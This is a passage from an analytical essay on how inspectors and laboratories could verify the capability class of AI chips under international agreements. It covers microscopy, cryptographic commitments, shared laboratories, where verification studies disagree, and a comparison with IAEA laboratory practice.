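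Using an optical microscope could help protect trade secrets. Visible light can't resolve the transistors on a modern chip, but it can show an accelerator's cores, which are millimetres across. The parties could allow optical photographs for counting cores and measuring the die, and bar electron microscopes from most of the chip. They would still need one electron image to check whether the transistors are planar. The laboratory could take it at an agreed spot, record the answer and delete the image in front of both sides.

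This would work for an ordinary accelerator, but not for a chip like Nvidia's H20 if its class depended on whether anyone could restore its disabled circuitry. To find out, an analyst would have to trace the fuse circuits at high resolution, the examination a maker would most want to prevent.

The parties could also run a laboratory together. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking AI computations in a data centre that both sides trust, possibly staffed by people who live on site and have little contact with the outside. A chip laboratory could work the same way. Technicians from both countries would use the same instruments, and only the agreed measurements would leave the building. The technicians would still remember what they had seen, so the chip's maker would have to trust the restrictions on them.

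Alternatively, the maker could lodge its design file in advance without revealing it. This would require a cryptographic tool called a commitment, which Harack and colleagues describe. The maker runs the file through a one-way function to produce a short string of characters, and hands over only the string. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the maker can't later substitute a different file, because it would produce a different string.

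To apply this method to a chip, the maker could divide the layout into thousands of tiles and give the inspector a string for each. After the chips were made, the inspector would choose a few tiles at random. The maker would reveal the parts of the layout file for those tiles, and the laboratory would photograph only the matching parts of the die. Most of the design would stay secret. Checking a few tiles would be enough to catch a different design, but not a small hidden circuit such as a spare fuse.

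The comparison is also difficult. Even at 28 nm, the software in the blind test by Puschner and colleagues missed some of the replaced cells. To learn what the circuit does, an inspector would also have to match the layout to the code in which engineers describe its function. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists that step as an open research problem.

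A maker could also deposit a few finished chips as reference samples, so that the laboratory would only have to check for a match. Harack and colleagues object that there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. This is a serious problem when looking for a hidden backdoor, because one altered chip might expose the data of a whole cluster. Classification is less demanding, because two chips with the same die area, matrix units, active cores and clock rate have the same TPP and performance density, even if they differ in small ways. A maker would also have to alter many chips to gain much computing power, and Harack and colleagues accept that random inspections might limit cheating on that scale.

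### Where the verification studies disagree

The main studies of AI verification mostly cover where chips are, what their owners use them for and whether they contain hidden features. None includes an attempt to measure a chip's capability class, but their conclusions differ on how much an inspector can learn from the hardware.

In 2023, Baker was fairly optimistic that inspections, cameras and human sources would provide three layers of defence against tampering with chips at declared sites. Similar methods had worked well in nuclear arms control. But the plan relies on inspectors confirming that a chip is unaltered, and it doesn't specify how they would do so. Baker lists developing secure, affordable ways to do this as one of two essential preparations, so the optimism depends on solving the problem that a laboratory would face.

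Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments were willing. Their inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres and check that a random sample is present, which is easier than determining a chip's capability class. They borrow the American criteria for which chips are covered, so they take classification as given.

Harack and colleagues are the most pessimistic about finished chips. They regard hardware in general as quite verifiable, but not advanced semiconductors, unless the parties build them together. No known technique can image tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers without destroying the chip. Inspectors can reliably image simpler chips made on older processes, but these would be slower. Harack and colleagues recommend research into how far inspection of finished chips can go.

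Inspectors can't verify every transistor, but this matters for classification mainly when a chip's class depends on something hidden, such as a way to restore disabled cores.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues instead looked for ways to avoid relying on the AI chip at all. Drawing partly on 18 expert interviews, they describe six largely independent layers of verification. Two use external devices that intercept data between chips or measure power use. These devices could be added to existing chips, but someone would have to design and vet them first. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every obstacle they identified, but they expect the technical layers to remain vulnerable until much more research is done.

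Human sources could matter a great deal for disabled hardware, but the studies also differ on how effective they would be. An engineer who had designed a secret way to restore cores could quickly explain it, while a laboratory might spend months looking for it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, including for claims about chip production. Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues see severe limits when the stakes are high, since a state could share the secret only with people it trusts or keep those who know it away from inspectors. This last objection is strong for a fuse circuit, which a small team could design, but weaker for a scheme to unlock thousands of chips in ordinary data centres, where many more people would notice the change.

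Classification would matter less under an agreement that monitored how the chips were used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes continuous on-site verification and would require chips to be switched off if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

### What the IAEA has and chip inspectors lack

The IAEA has laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and sends samples to laboratories in member states. It labels the samples with codes so that analysts don't know which country a sample came from. Several laboratories can analyse parts of the same sample, which makes it harder for a state to blame an unwelcome result on one laboratory's bias.

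| What the IAEA has for uranium | Nearest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|
| its own laboratories and a network in member states | commercial laboratories with private clients |
| coded samples that hide the country of origin | none, because the layout often reveals the designer |
| samples that several laboratories can share | possible for some measurements |
| certified reference materials | commercial chips that analysts have measured before |
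| published targets for measurement uncertainty | none |
| documented custody from the site to the laboratory | proposals only |

A chip is harder to share between laboratories than a bottle of uranium hexafluoride. Two laboratories can run the same board one after the other, but only one can take it apart. If each laboratory gets its own chip, a difference in the results may reflect a real difference between the samples. Kirin 9030 phones, for example, contained memory from two makers. Process measurements are an exception, because the parties could cut a die in half and each measure the transistor spacings on one piece.

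Chip laboratories have an excellent reference for length in the silicon crystal, whose atomic pattern repeats every 0.543 nanometres. An analyst can use this spacing to calibrate an electron microscope, so two laboratories that distrust each other could still agree on a gate pitch. No comparable reference exists for throughput. The parties would need a set of working accelerators whose active cores, work per cycle and clock rate they had all verified, and would have to replace them as designs changed.

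The IAEA began with fewer powers than it has now. Its first inspection system covered only research and experimental reactors, and states would then have seen unannounced inspections as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty, according to a history that Baker quotes. Governments could start just as modestly with chips. Laboratories in China, the United States and a few other countries could each examine the same models of old accelerator, which have few secrets left to protect, and compare their measurements.
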